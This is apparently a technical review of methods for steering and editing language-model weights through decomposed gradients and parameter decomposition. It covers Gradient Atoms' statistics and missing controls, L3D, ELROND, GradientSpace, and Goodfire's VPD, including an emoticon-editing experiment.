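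Sparse autoencoder features can have the same problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer" after reading the texts that activated it most. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature removed the disclaimers. At a moderate strength, the model spoke like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

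### How much could be chance?

If a model's true rate is 50%, the standard error of the rate measured on 100 questions is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent rates is $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$, or about 7 points, so the 12-point rise in yes/no answers is only 1.7 standard errors.

Reporting the best of ten models further weakens the evidence. If none of the ten settings had any effect, and each measured rate varied independently around 50% with a standard error of 5 points, the highest of the ten would be about 8 points above the true rate on average. The last column below applies the same assumptions to each behaviour's unsteered rate.

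| Change | Size in points | Standard errors | Chance of a change this large from ten settings with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers, increase | +12 | 1.7 | about 21% |
| Code, increase | +16 | 2.3 | about 7% |
| Code, decrease | −14 | 2.1 | about 13% |
| Bulleted lists, increase | +61 | 11.6 | negligible |

The increases of 5 points for missing input and 1 point for numbered lists could easily be due to chance. The falls to 0% and 8% are far too large to be due to chance, so those atoms certainly changed the output in some way.

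These percentages are probably too pessimistic, because all the models for an atom answered the same questions. The standard error of the 12-point rise would be only 3.2 points if 12 answers switched to yes/no and none switched away from it, but 6.8 points if 30 switched to it and 18 switched away. The paper gives only totals, so either is possible.

A steady trend across strengths is also less likely to occur by chance than a single high score. Five rates that vary at random will be in ascending order once in 120 times. Rosser reports a steady trend in both directions for bulleted lists and in at least one direction for four of the five atoms, though for yes/no answers that direction may be the decrease.

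*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes to a model's weights, kept the 20 with the highest scores, and tested those again on new questions. On school mathematics problems, an average of only 20% of the selected changes still improved the score. Picking the best of ten strengths also inflates the result, though less than picking from 300 random changes. One could correct for this in the same way, by choosing the strength on half of the questions and reporting the rate on the other half.

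### Suppression or broken output?

The detectors check for a pattern, so any text without it counts as suppression. The answer "Okay." scores zero on all five detectors, as does a page of random words. Rosser notes that the yes/no model lost coherence at high strengths, so the fall from 39% to 0% may be partly due to incoherent output. This objection applies less strongly to the decreases for lists, because a model that gives very short answers will also write fewer lists.

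The lowest rate for code was 28%, two-thirds of the unsteered rate, so Rosser overstates the results in the discussion by saying that all five behaviours fell to near zero. Rosser uses that claim to argue that suppressing a behaviour is easier than amplifying it.

An automatic check for broken text would help, but a simple one can fail. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal lengths, detected no broken text at some settings where the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal. With one of their features, a behaviour appeared to rise and then fall as the feature's strength changed, entirely because the model was breaking down.

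Increases are harder to explain by broken text, which will seldom contain a proper code block. But a model stuck repeating lines that start with dashes would pass the bullet detector, so someone needs to read the answers behind the 94%.

The effect was also indiscriminate. Only about 60 of the 100 questions invited a bulleted list, so that figure means at least about 34 of the neutral questions received one too. The atom made the model more likely to use bullets in general, rather than better at judging when a list is useful.

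### Why coherence did not predict the effect

The two list atoms have the same coherence, 0.103, yet one raised its behaviour by 61 points and the other by 1. The yes/no atom is six times as coherent and raised its behaviour by 12 points. Five atoms are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that coherence does not reliably predict the size of the effect.

Rosser's explanation is that some behaviours could not increase much. The unsteered model already wrote numbered lists in 58% of its answers, close to the share of questions that invited them. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the bullet atom pushed the use of lists well above that share by adding them where nobody had asked for them.

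A more basic reason is that coherence does not measure how a change affects behaviour. For a measurement function $m$, such as the log-probability of starting an answer with a bullet, the effect is roughly $\alpha \langle \nabla m, v \rangle$, where $v$ is the atom's parameter vector, and coherence does not involve $\nabla m$. For instance, the yes/no documents may mostly teach the model how to answer questions that already call for a yes or no. Their gradients could agree closely without making the model answer other questions that way.

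Coherence does seem to track how uniform the answers are. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combined five question sets with seven answer formats, including yes/no, lettered options and JSON (a standard layout for structured data), to make 35 datasets of 64 examples each. It compared the datasets' gradients in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. After a correction for noise, gradients from datasets with different questions but the same type of answer had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while those from datasets with the same questions but different types of answer had a similarity of about zero.

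This result supports the suspicion that the most coherent atoms represent answer formats more than tasks. That would explain why the yes/no atom ranks so high, without implying that the atom should steer well. However, Kim and colleagues used gradients for the whole transformer body, while Rosser's gradients cover only the attention adapters, so the balance between format and task could differ.

Low coherence also need not mean a blurred direction. At a coherence of 0.1, only about a tenth of each gradient's squared length may be common to the group, but averaging the gradients preserves that part while the unrelated parts mostly cancel:

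| Documents averaged | Common part's share of the average's squared length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 143 | 94% |

The bullet atom was active in 143 documents. Dictionary learning can combine weak evidence from many documents into a fairly clean direction, and it does not do this by simply averaging them.

Guo, Li and Chen make a similar argument about sparse autoencoders in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). Researchers usually find features by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs, then steer with them. But two models could give identical outputs for every activation that ordinary text produces and still respond differently when their activations are shifted in a new direction. Scores based only on ordinary text cannot distinguish these models. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly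 speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues instead use the gradient of the output to predict the effect of an intervention. When they switched off single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to ordinary activations. The same idea would work for atoms. Computing $\nabla m$ once for bulleted answers and taking its inner product with each of the 500 parameter vectors would rank the atoms by predicted effect. This requires naming a behaviour, but only after the search has finished.

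### Random directions as a control

Rosser did not test random directions, so part of each effect could come from changing the weights in any direction. Random changes can alter the format of answers. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 3,000 times, kept the 50 best versions and had them vote on school mathematics problems, reaching 86.7% accuracy. Of the test questions, 19.0% were newly marked correct only because the answer format had improved, and another 12.3% because the model now got the answer right. A typical random change would do much less, because these 50 were the best of 3,000.

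*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained similar gains with the weights frozen, by adding a fixed set of random numbers to the model's next-token scores. This suggests another easy control for the bullet atom, which is to raise the bullet character's score by a constant. If that produced equally good lists, the atom would have little effect beyond making that one token more likely.

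A fairer random control than a vector drawn from the full parameter space is a random mixture of the 6,800 high-curvature axes that contain the atoms, mapped back in the same way and scaled to change the model's predictions by the same amount overall. A random vector in the full space has only about 0.3% of its squared length along those axes. At equal length, it would disturb the model far less than an atom does, which would bias the comparison in the atom's favor.

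Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a matched control of this kind for activations. They scaled random directions to change the length and angle of the residual stream as much as their features did. Suppressing three features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, while the random directions did so in 6 of 2,400, which is good evidence that the particular features mattered. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's words by about a third.

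Such a control can also show that a gradient-based selection does worse than a random one, as happened in a task other than steering. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) used gradients to select 10% of the entries in LoRA's $B$ matrices in an attempt to limit what a model forgets when it learns new tasks. A random selection of the same size did better, and did so again in all four runs on a second model family.

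The other atoms would also be useful controls. Adding the arithmetic atom and counting bullets, or adding the bullet atom and counting requests for missing input, would show whether each atom mainly affects its own behaviour. If several atoms suppressed all five behaviours, the more likely explanation would be a general shift towards short or broken answers.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

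Steering with the plain average gradient of an atom's documents would test whether the sparse decomposition improves the direction. The average should get the same curvature correction as the atom, so that the two differ only in how they combine the documents. If the average steered equally well, dictionary learning would still be useful for finding the group of documents, but not for computing the vector.

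Results from activation steering do not settle whether sparse autoencoders would outperform simple baselines. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a benchmark in which the baselines did better, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can perform better.

Activation steering on the same five behaviours would show whether changing the weights has any advantage. The forum post *steering language models with weight arithmetic* makes this comparison for directions obtained from pairs of fine-tuned models, and reports that the weight directions often generalise further. Its directions start from a named behaviour, so the finding may not carry over to atoms. Asking for bullet points in the prompt is an even simpler baseline. An atom that doesn't beat prompting could still be useful for discovering behaviours, but it wouldn't be the better way to get a list.

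Rosser also ran no general capability tests. An exam such as MMLU and the loss on ordinary text, measured at the strength that gave 94% bullets, would show whether steering had reduced the model's knowledge or writing quality. The result establishes strong control over the format of answers but doesn't measure their quality.

No independent replication or follow-up of the steering test seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the evidence still comes from one model, one fine-tuning set and one learned dictionary. The original test would be easy to repeat because Rosser has released the code and the test needs only 5,500 short answers (eleven models answering 100 questions for each of five atoms). Most of the missing controls need only more answers from altered copies of the same model.

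## Do other decompositions of gradients give usable weight directions?

Few other methods have turned decomposed gradients into directions and then moved a model's weights along them. One worked in toy models. Another worked in a small language model, but its test disrupted behaviour instead of steering it. The method with the most thorough steering tests works on image generators and changes the prompt's representation rather than the weights.

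### Gradients between pairs of samples

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start from a different gradient than Rosser, who uses the loss on each training document. Their method, L3D, takes a sample $x_i$, picks another sample $x_r$ at random, and measures the divergence $D$ between the model's two outputs. It holds the output for $x_r$ fixed and computes how the divergence would change with each weight:

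$$g = \nabla_W D\big(f(x_i, W), \, y_r\big), \qquad y_r = f(x_r, W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is the trained weights. The divergence is squared error for toy models that output plain numbers, and Kullback–Leibler divergence for networks that output probabilities. The method needs inputs but no correct answers, so it describes what a finished model computes, not how training on a particular dataset would change it.

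A small example shows why a random reference works. Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and outputs $(w_1 x_1, w_2 x_2)$. For the input (1, 0) it outputs (1, 0). With squared error, a reference output of (0, 1) gives the gradient (2, 0), and a reference of (3, 0) gives (−4, 0). The reference affects the gradient's sign and size, but the gradient always lies along $w_1$ because $w_2$ doesn't affect the output for this input. Gradients from many pairs can therefore show which weights act together.

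L3D learns an encoder $V^{\text{in}}$, which turns each gradient into one coefficient per direction, and a decoder $V^{\text{out}}$, which rebuilds the gradient from the coefficients:

$$g \approx V^{\text{out}} \Lambda V^{\text{in}} g$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ keeps the largest 10% of the coefficients in a batch and sets the others to zero. L3D closely resembles a sparse autoencoder trained on gradients, except that each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ is a low-rank change to the network's weight matrices. Each column has one entry per weight, so L3D doesn't need to map an atom back from a compressed, whitened space.

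### What happened when the weights moved

Chrisman and colleagues measured reconstruction error as the length of the missing part of the gradient divided by the length of the whole gradient.

| Network | Directions | Reconstruction error | Weights moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy: squeezes 5 features into 2 hidden numbers and restores them | 5 | 19% | Yes |
| Toy: computes 10 weighted sums of 10 inputs | 10 | 6.4% | No |
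| Toy: squares each of 5 inputs, using 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% | Yes |
| TinyStories-8M, one attention block | 100 | 40% | No |
| MobileNet-v3-small, one convolutional block | 100 | 23% | No |

In the model that restores features, each direction corresponded to one feature. A step along it mainly changed the output for that feature, and slightly changed the outputs for other features that interfered with it in the hidden layer. A large enough step switched the feature off.

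The squaring model is a harder test because its outputs are strongly nonlinear in the weights, so a gradient might poorly predict the effects of large steps. Each direction still mainly changed the output that squares one particular input. Large steps began to affect other outputs, but much less than the intended one, and steps along two directions at once changed the two outputs almost independently. The 32% error is less worrying than it looks, because keeping 10% of five coefficients leaves half a direction per sample on average, and even a perfect set of directions would then reconstruct the gradients badly.

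These toy models suit the method because their designers built them from separate computations and gave them inputs that use only a few at a time. In a language model the directions may overlap heavily, which could affect which vector is best to add. Chrisman and colleagues add columns of the decoder. If two columns are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, a step along $v_1$ also affects a sample whose gradient is $v_2$, at 0.6 times the rate. A step along $(1, -0.75)$ has the same first-order effect as $v_1$ on samples whose gradient is $v_1$, and none on samples whose gradient is $v_2$. An ideal encoder would learn this vector as its row for $v_1$, because its inner product with any gradient gives the coefficient of $v_1$. Adding encoder rows might therefore steer more selectively than adding decoder columns, though this would need testing for large steps.

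### Interpretable is not the same as steerable

Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories, using 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. For each direction, they found the texts it affected most and calculated which next-token scores would change fastest at the start of a step along it.

Many directions correspond to recognisable patterns. One acts after "Once upon" and mainly affects the scores of "a" and "an". Another acts after "Thank" and affects the score of "you", and a third acts after "Lily and" and affects the scores of other children's names. The researchers picked their favourites as the published examples, but they also list the full set and judge most of it interpretable.

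They did not move the weights of this model, so nobody knows whether a step along the "Once upon" direction would change the stories it writes. The lists of affected scores give some reason for doubt, because "a" and "an" are followed by fragments such as "SEC" and "irled", which have nothing to do with the phrase. Raising the score of a very improbable token does no harm at first, but a large step could bring such fragments into the text. The patterns are also much narrower than the behaviours people usually want to steer, such as refusing or writing lists.

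For MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier, the reconstruction error was lower, but many of the directions were harder to interpret and 40% went unused. A low error therefore doesn't guarantee directions that a person can understand.

### A test that disrupts a language model

Matena and Raffel did move the weights of a language model, SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters. They decompose curvature instead of individual loss gradients. They estimate a separate Fisher matrix for each example $x_i$ and approximate it by a sum of rank-one matrices that many examples share:

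$$F(x_i) \approx \sum_j W_{ij} \, h_j h_j^\top, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0$$

This matrix covers all the answers the model might give, whereas a loss gradient describes only one. That matters for an ambiguous question, where different parts of the network may support different answers. Matena and Raffel learned 512 or 2,048 components for each of four tasks: judging sentiment, identifying topics, recognising a user's intention and answering trivia questions. They mapped components back to the full set of weights and perturbed the model along them. They report that this selectively disrupts a component's role in the model's processing.

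This is good evidence that a decomposition can find weight directions that matter more for some inputs than others, but it doesn't show how to produce a chosen behaviour. The matrix $h_j h_j^\top$ is the same for $h_j$ and $-h_j$, and the predicted change in the model's output, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, is the same for a step $\delta$ and its opposite. So the decomposition predicts which examples a step will affect, but not whether the step makes a given answer more or less likely. One would have to try both signs, as Rosser did with atoms, and read the answers.

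### ELROND steers a word in the prompt

Rosser names *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) as the work closest in spirit to Gradient Atoms. It applies to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing random noise in steps, guided by a text prompt. Different starting noise gives different images for the same prompt, and *ELROND* uses these differences to find out what a model can vary.

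They generate 10,000 images from a prompt such as "A picture of a dog" and draw pairs from them. They add noise to one image, have the model predict the clean version, and measure the squared difference between that prediction and the other image. The gradient of this difference shows how to change the input to move the prediction from one dog towards the other.

The input in question is the embedding of the word "dog", a vector of 2,048 numbers in the main model tested, SDXL. The gradient is not taken with respect to the weights. The researchers collect 10,000 such gradients per concept and decompose them with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then add a direction $d$ to the embedding $e$:

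$$e' = e + \lambda d$$

This is much closer to activation steering than to weight steering, and the change applies to only one word in one prompt.

The tests are more thorough than those for Gradient Atoms. Skierś and colleagues found that, averaged over five concepts, their directions changed images by about 0.25 on a scale of perceptual difference, compared with about 0.08 for random vectors of the same length. A vision-language model compared 300 pairs of images for each method and judged that the intended attribute was the main difference in 97.7% of pairs with the autoencoder directions and 96.7% with PCA. The PCA subspace was also fairly stable, with a 93% overlap between the subspaces from two independent sets of images, but this doesn't show that individual autoencoder directions would recur.

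A faster version of SDXL tends to produce repetitive images. Adding random combinations of three of the directions also made its dog pictures statistically closer to the original model's. The distance between the two sets fell from 50.3 to 25.1 for dogs, but only from 104.0 to 99.6 for monsters. Some directions had no visible effect or produced odd textures, and strong changes to one subject could alter another in the same picture.

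There are several reasons why this success may not carry over to the weights of a language model:

- A word embedding has thousands of numbers, while even a small LoRA adapter has millions. A change to the embedding also acts only where the word occurs, but a change to the weights affects every prompt.
- The look of a dog depends largely on the word "dog". Habits such as answering briefly or using bullet points usually have no such word to act on.
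- Images vary continuously, so a squared error can pull a prediction part of the way towards another picture. Two answers with the same meaning can share hardly any words, and a loss computed token by token would treat them as very different.

A researcher could still borrow the basic idea by sampling many answers to the same prompt, computing a weight gradient for each, and decomposing the differences. This would hold the task constant and might reveal choices of style or format that differences between tasks would otherwise obscure.

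### Sorting examples without steering

Most methods that group gradients have another purpose. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) groups them to keep examples with conflicting gradients from interfering with one another in fine-tuning. It briefly trains a LoRA adapter on 5% of the data and computes the adapter's gradient for a sample of examples. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, finds the main directions among these gradients. A clustering algorithm then groups the gradients, and a further pass assigns every training example to the most similar group. Each group gets its own LoRA adapter, called an expert, and a small classifier chooses an expert for each new prompt.

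Adapters trained on the gradient groups raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B to 59.1% on a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics, compared with 48.1% for a single adapter. Adapters trained on random groups reached only 38.3%, so having several adapters doesn't explain the gain. Grouping by the similarity of the texts reached 53.3%, though with five groups instead of seven. The gradient groups also mixed subjects. One combined code with financial calculations, judging by its most characteristic words, which included "function", "return" and "price".

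These results support the premise that similar gradients reflect similar computations. They do not show that an average gradient would work as a steering vector, because Sridharan and colleagues use the averages only to sort examples. However, subtracting the briefly trained adapter from one of their experts gives a candidate steering vector, a task vector for a group of examples that nobody had to name. Adding it at different strengths would test whether clustering followed by ordinary training produces a vector that steers as well as a sparse atom.

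### Optimiser updates can hide what gradients show

Decomposing the changes that training makes to the weights, instead of the gradients, can go wrong, as Xu (2026) shows in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic with remainders. In this setting, they first memorise the training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. One transformer learned four operations at once: addition, subtraction, multiplication and the sum of two squares.

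Xu applied SVD to the optimiser's recent updates to the attention weights and to recent gradients, keeping three directions from each. Xu then moved the weights slightly along each direction and measured how much the model's "centroids" changed. A centroid is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the input, so it shows which input features the answer depends on. A ratio of 1 means that a direction changed the centroids no more than a typical random direction did.

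| Model | Directions from updates | Directions from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One operation (average peak ratio) | 3–9 | 121–220 |
| Four operations | 0.1–0.9 | 20–45, with a separate gradient for each operation |

In the model with four operations, directions from the updates did worse than random ones, even though the model had learned all four. One plausible reason is that the tasks conflict. If one task has the gradient (1, 3) and another has (1, −3), their sum is (2, 0), which loses the larger component of both gradients. The optimiser also mixes in earlier gradients, rescales each weight's update separately and shrinks the weights. The experiment changed the optimiser's contribution and the summing of tasks at the same time, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

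The finding supports Rosser's choice to decompose a separate gradient for each document. It also suggests caution about decomposing the difference between two saved models, because that difference is a sum of optimiser updates over all the training data.

The large ratios need careful interpretation, however, because gradients and centroids depend on many of the same derivatives inside the network. A step along a gradient will therefore change the centroids almost by construction. On addition, a single gradient with no decomposition reached a ratio of 648, higher than any of the SVD directions.

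Xu therefore ran a causal test, though only on models that learned one operation. During training on addition, Xu filtered the gradient for the attention weights to keep or remove three directions, and trained the other weights normally. The table gives the average number of steps before the model could solve new problems.

| Gradient for the attention weights | Steps |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3,358 |
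| Only the three discovered directions | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions | 1,425 |
| Discovered directions removed | 3,300 |
| Random directions removed | 3,358 |

Restricting the gradient to the discovered directions made learning 2.20 times as fast, but restricting it to random directions made learning 2.36 times as fast. With three runs per condition, that difference is within normal variation. Without the random control, the speed-up would have seemed to prove that the discovered directions were special. Removing the discovered directions did almost no harm, so a direction can have a large measured effect on a model's features without being necessary for learning them.

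This doesn't imply that random vectors would steer a finished model as well as atoms do. Xu drew new random directions at every step, so the weights could move in thousands of directions over training, while steering adds one fixed vector once. When Skierś and colleagues added fixed vectors in the image experiments, random vectors did much worse than the discovered ones.

### The methods compared

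| Work | Gradient | Decomposition | Model | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosser | Loss on each fine-tuning document, for LoRA weights | Sparse dictionary | Gemma-3 4B | Added five atoms to the weights, without a random control |
| Matena and Raffel | Log-probabilities of possible answers, combined in a Fisher matrix | Non-negative sum of rank-one matrices | SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | Perturbed the weights to disrupt components |
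| Chrisman and colleagues | Divergence between the outputs for two samples | Sparse sum of low-rank directions | Toy models, TinyStories-8M, MobileNet-v3-small | Moved the weights in toy models only |
| Skierś and colleagues | Difference between two images, for a word embedding | PCA or sparse autoencoder | SDXL, a faster version of it, and Flux Schnell | Changed the embedding, with a random control |
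| Sridharan and colleagues | Loss on each fine-tuning example, for LoRA weights | SVD and clustering | Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B | Trained an adapter per group but added no direction |
| Xu | Loss on each arithmetic task during training | SVD | Two-layer transformers | Restricted training to three directions, and random ones did as well |

All these methods learn their directions from a sample of gradients, and someone then has to work out what each direction means. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests instead splitting the weights themselves into interpretable pieces first, then expressing each training gradient as a combination of those pieces.

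## Can the weights themselves be split into parts that can be edited?

Gradient methods describe how training would change a model. Parameter decomposition instead splits a trained model's weights into small parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text. Researchers have edited one such part of a small language model by hand and changed the model's output as they intended, but fine-tuning on enough examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

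### A matrix as a sum of rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder $R$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + R$$

Each subcomponent works like the rank-one edits described earlier, with $v_c$ as its read direction and $u_c$ as its write direction.

Every matrix has infinitely many such sums. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1\\-1.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

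If the inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first sum needs only one of its parts at a time, because the other part outputs zero. The second sum always needs both. For the input (1, 0), its parts output (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), which add up to (3, 0). If the inputs were multiples of (1, 1.5) or (1, −1.5) instead, the second sum would need only one part at a time, and the first would need both. The best decomposition therefore depends on the inputs that the model receives as well as on its weights.

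A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Researchers allow this because a model can use overlapping directions to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers.

### From attribution to adversarial ablation

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, developed the current version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from two 2025 methods. One of these, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which components were needed for each input. It stored every component as a full-length parameter vector, so 1,000 components took as much memory as 1,000 copies of the model. Its results also depended heavily on the training settings.

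Stochastic parameter decomposition replaced the full-length vectors with rank-one subcomponents and tested them by removing random combinations of them. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to pulling blocks out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. Most of the work on both methods used toy models.

VPD is the first of the three to decompose a whole language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper from Goodfire, applies it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. VPD decomposes all 24 weight matrices in the model's layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The researchers allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 remained in use after training. Processing a token takes an average of 205 of these, or about 2%.

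### Four requirements

VPD trains the subcomponents to meet four criteria:

- Parameter faithfulness: the subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights, and the remainder is small.
- Minimality: each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: any set of subcomponents that includes the needed ones gives the same output as the full model.
- Simplicity: each subcomponent does as little as possible.

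A second neural network predicts how much each token needs each subcomponent. Its prediction, the causal importance $g_c$, lies between 0 and 1. VPD then runs the model with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c \, u_c v_c^\top + m_R R, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must have a multiplier $m_c$ of 1. If its importance is 0, the multiplier can take any value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The remainder always has an importance of 0. One penalty keeps the altered model's predictions close to the original's, and another keeps the importances low.

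Simplicity needs its own penalty because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs, and editing it would then change both. Two subcomponents with the same write direction can merge into one that reads along the sum of their read directions. If no token needs both, merging them doesn't raise the number of subcomponents per token, so minimality doesn't favor keeping them separate. Goodfire's researchers saw signs of this in some subcomponents, which seemed to do one job when the inner product of the input and the read direction was strongly positive and a different job when it was strongly negative.

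VPD therefore penalizes each use of a subcomponent more when many tokens need it. If $n$ tokens in a batch fully need a subcomponent, the penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1 + n)$. This gives about 88 for one subcomponent needed by 20 tokens, but about 69 in total for two subcomponents needed by 10 tokens each, so splitting lowers the penalty.

### Why random removals are not enough

If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A method that removed all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents together would wrongly classify both as unneeded.

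Random removals catch this when there is only one pair, but they can miss a larger version of the same problem. For example, 50 of 100 subcomponents might each raise an output by 0.1 while the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. When all of them are present, their total effect is zero. With random multipliers between 0 and 1, the errors mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.3. Keeping only the 50 that raise the output moves it by 5. The adversarial part of VPD searches for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the multipliers to damage the output as much as possible.

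A test on bracket closing shows the difference in a real model. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. The researchers found a set of 14 subcomponents that still predicted the bracket with the others removed in the ordinary way. The same set failed completely when the adversarial search chose the others' multipliers. For a shorter prompt with only "u" after the bracket, a set selected to withstand the search contained 162 subcomponents. The small set identifies some important parts but understates how many take part.

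The strict requirement also prevents a decomposition from memorising its data. Without it, a decomposition could have a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text when all the others are removed. A final component could make them all add up to the original weights. This decomposition would need only one component per text, but it would not show how the model works. It fails VPD's test because leaving some of the other components in place ruins the output.

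This matters for editing because a change to the weights applies to every text. A developer who deletes a subcomponent needs to know that the model's output will stay the same on texts that don't rely on it, whatever else the model contains.

### Making emoticons look surprised

Goodfire's researchers tested editing on emoticons, such as ":)". They wanted the model to complete every emoticon with an "o", which makes a surprised face. Replacing a token everywhere wouldn't work, because most colons aren't part of emoticons.

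They found six subcomponents in one matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons and had little or no activity elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. They edited one of these, 2.mlp.down:2359, which is subcomponent 2359 of the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's output in layer 2, the third of the four layers.

The edit keeps the read direction and replaces the write direction. Let $\hat u_o$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "o", scaled to length 1. The new matrix is

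$$W' = W - (u_c + \alpha \hat u_o) \, v_c^\top$$

The term $\alpha \hat u_o$ has a minus sign because this subcomponent's inner product $v_c \cdot h$ is negative on emoticons. If the inner product is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edit cancels the old contribution of $-2u_c$ and adds $6\hat u_o$, which makes "o" more likely.

The researchers measured unwanted changes in two ways, both using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predictions:

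- The surrounding measure covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each token that needs the subcomponent.
- The global measure covers tokens from the whole dataset that do not need it.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. Training rewarded "o" after the emoticon's first character and penalised changes in the predictions for the surrounding tokens. With 10 training examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on the surrounding measure but worse on the global one, and with 947 it did better on both.

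Each example is 41 tokens long, so LoRA overtook the edit with fewer than 40,000 tokens of training text. The edit needed no training, but the decomposition behind it did. LoRA is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a single change and can collect a thousand examples. The decomposition becomes more attractive when good examples are hard to find, or when someone wants many different edits, since it only has to be trained once.

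The task also favoured the edit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the example cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted only to emoticons. A broad habit such as answering in bulleted lists might depend on hundreds of subcomponents that also have other functions. Success was measured by the probability of "o" at tokens where the chosen subcomponent was active. This excluded emoticons that rely only on the other five subcomponents, so the result doesn't show that the model would finish every emoticon with "o".

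However, this was the first editing technique the researchers tried. The added vector may disturb the one layer that follows the edited layer. The researchers suggest looking for a direction that still raises the score of "o" but interferes less with that last layer. They also propose a hybrid in which LoRA learns one direction of a rank-one change, while the other stays fixed to that of a chosen subcomponent.

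### Removing a part is safer than redirecting it

VPD's training tests multipliers between 0 and 1, so it covers edits that delete or weaken a subcomponent on texts that don't need it, but not edits that give the subcomponent a new write direction.

A subcomponent can respond to a token where it has little effect on the output, because later layers may ignore or cancel the vector it writes. Suppose $v_c \cdot h$ is −0.5 at such a token, so the original contribution, $-0.5u_c$, is harmless. After the edit with $\alpha = 3$, the same response adds $1.5\hat u_o$, which the later layers weren't trained to cancel. The causal importance network would have marked the token as irrelevant, but it is a separate analysis tool, so it can't switch off the edited subcomponent when the model runs.

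Deletion worked as expected in the bracket example. Removing one feed-forward subcomponent from the original model lowered the probability of the closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another instead lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model shifted towards other closing marks, such as a round parenthesis, so it still seemed to predict that something needed closing. This is a single prompt, but weight editing aims for this kind of selective change.

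### How well the decomposition holds up

The decomposed model has a loss of 2.72 with all the subcomponents present and only the remainder left out, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises the loss to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the parts that VPD marks as unneeded still account for a noticeable share of the model's ability.

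Adversarial removal does much more damage. The table shows how far the predictions move from the original model's as the search for harmful multipliers gets longer.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

These divergences come from changing subcomponents that were supposed not to matter. If the divergence is in natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.83 means that the tokens the original model would produce become about 2.3 times less likely on average. At 3.84 they become nearly 50 times less likely, and at 40.2 the model has effectively stopped working.

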